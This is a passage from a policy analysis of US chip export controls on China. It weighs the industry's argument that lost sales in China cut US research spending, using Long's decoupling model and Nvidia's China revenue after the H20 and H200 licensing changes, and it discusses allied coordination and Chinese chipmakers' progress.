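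Jetten's complaint sounds like ITI's, but Flynn wants allied controls to match the American ones, while Jetten believes that existing agreements already deal with the security concerns, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, took a position between the two, saying that allies should consult and agree on controls, according to *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. His position leaves open what happens when allies cannot agree.

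Washington faces the same dilemma as in 2022, with more at stake for its allies. While it negotiates, Chinese factories can keep buying unrestricted equipment and servicing the machines they have. If it restricts only US companies, foreign competitors may take their sales, and allies may follow late or only in part, as they did in 2023. Forcing allies to comply could prevent their toolmakers from taking those sales for as long as they need American technology, but it would also give them a reason to stop using it. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warned of Chinese retaliation and disruption to supplies of memory chips made in China.

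Flynn's advice to work with allies is sensible, but it leaves open how long to wait for them. A bill in Congress would give them 150 days to change their rules. It could pass in December as part of the annual defense legislation, and if the 150 days run from enactment, the deadline would fall around May 2027.

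## The argument that the controls weaken US companies

ITI's other main argument is that selling fewer chips in China leaves US companies with less revenue to spend on research and development, which shrinks their technical lead. Meanwhile, the Chinese customers they turn away buy from Chinese chipmakers, which can spend the money on their own research. This argument would apply even if every ally matched the US controls.

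Oxman made ITI's version of this argument in House testimony on April 15, 2026, more than three years after the first rule. He called access to foreign markets "a primary driver of U.S. industry success and innovation". He cited the industry's figures, which put foreign sales at three-quarters of total sales and research spending at 20 percent of revenue. He added that selling abroad shows companies what their competitors are doing. But he did not name the 2022 or 2023 rules or say that they had reduced any company's research, and his figure for foreign sales covers every country, not just China. He also supported a $215 million budget increase for BIS, partly to enforce the existing controls.

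The Semiconductor Industry Association had made the argument in more detail in January 2024, in its comments on the October 2023 chip rule. It used the Boston Consulting Group's term "virtuous innovation cycle" for the way foreign sales pay for the research that keeps US technology ahead. It also quoted a December 2023 Commerce Department report, which acknowledged that export controls "may reduce" the money companies have for research. The government therefore accepted the link, and the disagreement is about how large the effect is and whether the controls justify it.

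### From lost sales to lost research

Suppose a US chip company has revenue of $10 billion and spends 20 percent of it, or $2 billion, on research. A new control costs it $1 billion of sales in China, which reduces its revenue by 10 percent. If it still spends 20 percent of its revenue on research, its research budget also falls by 10 percent, to $1.8 billion.

The company might not keep that share fixed. It could go on spending $2 billion, about 22 percent of its smaller revenue, and accept a lower profit. If it had more orders than it could fill, it could sell the chips meant for China to other customers and lose little revenue. It could also cut research by more than 10 percent, because designing a chip costs about the same however many customers are allowed to buy it, and some designs are no longer worth starting in a smaller market.

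Nvidia's revenue rose 65 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, while its research spending fell from 9.9 to 8.6 percent of revenue, according to the company's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Research spending still grew by a little over 40 percent. If it also falls more slowly than sales in a downturn, the calculation that treats research as a fixed share of revenue overstates the damage. However, one company's spending during a boom is weak evidence that this would happen.

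Nvidia also has much more cash than it spends on research. In the three months to April 26, 2026, it spent $6.3 billion on research and $20.2 billion on buying back its own shares. Extra revenue from China would probably have gone to shareholders before research. A company with thin profits, or one that depends heavily on Chinese customers, would find it harder to maintain its research spending if it lost sales.

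### Estimates of the possible loss

According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, China accounted for 35 percent of US chip sales in 2022. The 2022 and 2023 rules blocked much less than that share, because they did not restrict most ordinary chips.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which is separate from ITI, models larger losses. The model starts from 2024, when US companies sold about $77 billion of chips in China and spent $56.2 billion on research. It removes part or all of the sales in China, then estimates the lost research spending by multiplying the lost revenue by 17.7 percent, the share of revenue that US chip companies spent on research that year.

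| Scenario | Share of China revenue lost | Lost sales in the first year | Reduction in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | About $14 billion (24%) |
| Half decoupling | 50% | $38.4 billion | About $7 billion |
| Quarter decoupling | 25% | $19.2 billion | About $3 billion |
| Entity List restrictions only | 10% | $7.7 billion | About $1 billion |

The 24 percent figure follows from the model's assumptions that China provides about 24 percent of US chip companies' revenue and that the companies spend a fixed share of revenue on research. Losing China therefore cuts research spending by the same percentage. Long called the fixed share conservative, arguing that companies usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls, but Nvidia's recent accounts suggest the opposite.

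Long chose the percentages in the four scenarios as hypothetical cases, not as estimates of what the 2022 and 2023 rules cost, and noted that the United States had imposed only "a limited set of export controls". The model leaves out the foreign direct product rule, so foreign companies can pick up everything US companies lose. Under full decoupling, companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain about $62 billion and Chinese companies only $9 billion, so most of the money would go to companies outside China, at least at first. AI chips are probably an exception, since allied companies had few to offer.

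SIA's 35 percent for 2022 and Long's 24 percent for 2024 may be based on different ways of counting sales in China, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of the controls' effect.

### What happened to sales in China

US chip companies had revenue of $318 billion in 2024, just over half of the world market, by Long's figures. (Oxman gave the same amount for 2025, but the report he cited was published in July 2025.) Two years after the first rule, the US industry as a whole still led the world market.

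Nvidia was more exposed than most companies because the rules targeted its main products. The *Segment Information* in its accounts lists revenue across all products from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year ending | Revenue from Chinese customers | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
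| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the first full fiscal year after the October 2023 rules. One likely reason is the H20. Nvidia announced this chip for China in November 2023, after BIS had controlled the A800 and the similar H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but the company could still sell weaker ones there in large numbers.

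The fall came after the US government also restricted the H20 in April 2025. The government has since changed its policy on individual chips several times. The table draws on Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), its later quarterly accounts and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

| Date | US decision | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | A $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments |
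| August 2025 | Licensed some H20 sales, expecting at least 15 percent of the revenue | About $60 million in sales |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing applications for the more powerful H200 case by case | No H200 revenue by late April; $2.4 billion of licensed sales from the H200's chip family in the quarter to October 25 |

Nvidia then stopped shipping these chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, said so on November 17 but did not explain why. US policy was only part of the difficulty. Washington had approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, AsiaOne reported. The US terms also added to the cost, because the chips, which are made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States for inspection and incurred a 25 percent tariff there.

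This complicates ITI's argument, because lifting a US control no longer guarantees the sale. Nvidia wrote that it could not offer a competitive data-center product that both governments would approve. But Beijing's resistance may be partly a reaction to the controls. After members of Congress proposed mandatory features in US chips, China's government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written after the October 2023 rules, had already judged that China no longer saw the United States as a reliable supplier and that trade was unlikely to return to what it had been. If so, the controls may have caused US companies to lose sales that they cannot recover by getting licenses later.

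The newest restriction also affects sales outside China. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, about that of 2,400 Nvidia A100s. The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. At the same time, BIS formally rescinded most of the worldwide chip rule that ITI had opposed in January 2025.

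The evidence on chipmaking equipment is less precise. CSIS described the effect on some US equipment companies' revenue as "significant" and saw a long-term risk to their research. But it reported that Chinese companies were still buying American machines under exemptions and licenses, which some observers thought the government was handing out "like they're candy".

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) noted that Chinese toolmakers won 47 percent of the equipment tenders by Chinese chip factories from January to August 2023. Without a figure for earlier years, it is hard to tell how much of that share was due to the controls. SIA also said that limits on servicing American machines were pushing Chinese makers of older chips, which the rules were not meant to restrict, to replace those machines with Chinese ones.

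### Why record revenue does not settle the question

In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the total. Any harm from the controls should be measured against what Nvidia would have earned in the same period without them. Spending on AI data centers outside China would have raised its revenue in either case, so the growth does not show that the controls did no harm.

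By a rough calculation, Nvidia could have lost about $27 billion in sales to Chinese customers in the year to January 2026, despite the boom. This assumes that those customers would still have provided 19 percent of its revenue and that sales to everyone else would have been the same. Sales to Chinese customers would then have been about $47 billion instead of $19.7 billion. Nvidia spent 8.6 percent of its revenue on research that year, and at that rate the lost sales would have paid for about $2.3 billion of research, roughly an eighth of what it spent.

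This is only an illustration. The real loss would be smaller if Nvidia had too few chips to meet demand, or if Beijing would have discouraged purchases anyway. It could be larger because the 2022 and 2023 rules were already keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China when the share was 19 percent.

Still, Nvidia spent 58 percent more on research in the quarter to April 2026 than a year earlier, even though its shipments to China of data-center chips in the H20 and H200 family fell from $4.6 billion to zero. If the controls have hurt its research budget so far, they have only slowed its growth. A company without AI customers elsewhere to replace the Chinese ones could have fared much worse, and Nvidia might too if the AI boom ended.

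### China's chipmakers since 2022

The last part of the argument is that the controls strengthen Chinese competitors. Oxman noted that Huawei released a phone chip in 2023 made in a Chinese factory with a 7-nanometer-class process, and that Huawei was trying to sell AI chips in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Nvidia said that its exclusion from China had helped competitors "build larger developer and customer ecosystems". Programmers write AI software for particular chips, so each customer that moves to Huawei makes Huawei's chips more useful to the next one. Calculations of lost research money leave out this effect, which could matter more than the lost money in the long run. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the effect is plausible.

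The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that extending the controls to less advanced products gives a Chinese competitor a much larger protected market, which can justify the huge investment needed to catch up. If the controls cover only the most advanced products, it said, the competitor has little commercial reason to make that investment. This argument favors narrow controls, which BIS also said it wanted.

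But China's drive for self-reliance began well before 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, its government adopted a plan in 2014 to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, and it has tended to restrict foreign companies' access to its market as Chinese companies became more capable. US companies would probably have lost some of these sales eventually, even without the controls. The controls could still have sped this up by changing what private companies wanted. Before 2022, a Chinese internet company had little commercial reason to choose a weaker domestic chip, but afterward it had to consider whether it could rely on getting American ones.

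Chinese substitutes also have weaknesses. CSIS reported that SMIC had probably made Huawei's phone chip on ASML's DUV machines with the help of American tools. It said yields (the share of chips that work) might be lower and costs higher than with more advanced equipment, but warned that companies with cheap state-backed capital could compete anyway. BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of US controls. To that extent, Huawei's progress came from gaps in the controls as well as the incentive they created.

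Chinese buyers' behavior in 2026 suggests that the gap remains. AsiaOne reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, despite Beijing's restrictions. Nvidia had by then released two newer generations of chips. The companies would have had little reason to want the H200 if they could get enough equally good chips at home.

### Whether a security benefit can justify the loss

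Looser US controls before 2018 brought in revenue for American companies but also helped China develop competitive capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US lead depends on both countries' progress, so a control that slowed American research a little and Chinese chipmaking a lot would widen the lead, even if American companies earned less.

The government could reasonably accept some commercial loss even if the lead stayed the same, because a security benefit would not appear in any company's accounts. But such a benefit is hard to measure, and CSIS called the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow China's progress in chips "a hypothesis—nothing more".

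Some opponents of the controls reply that selling chips is good for security because it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. The Chinese government weakened that argument when it held back most imports of the H200, an American chip better than any its own industry could supply in sufficient numbers.
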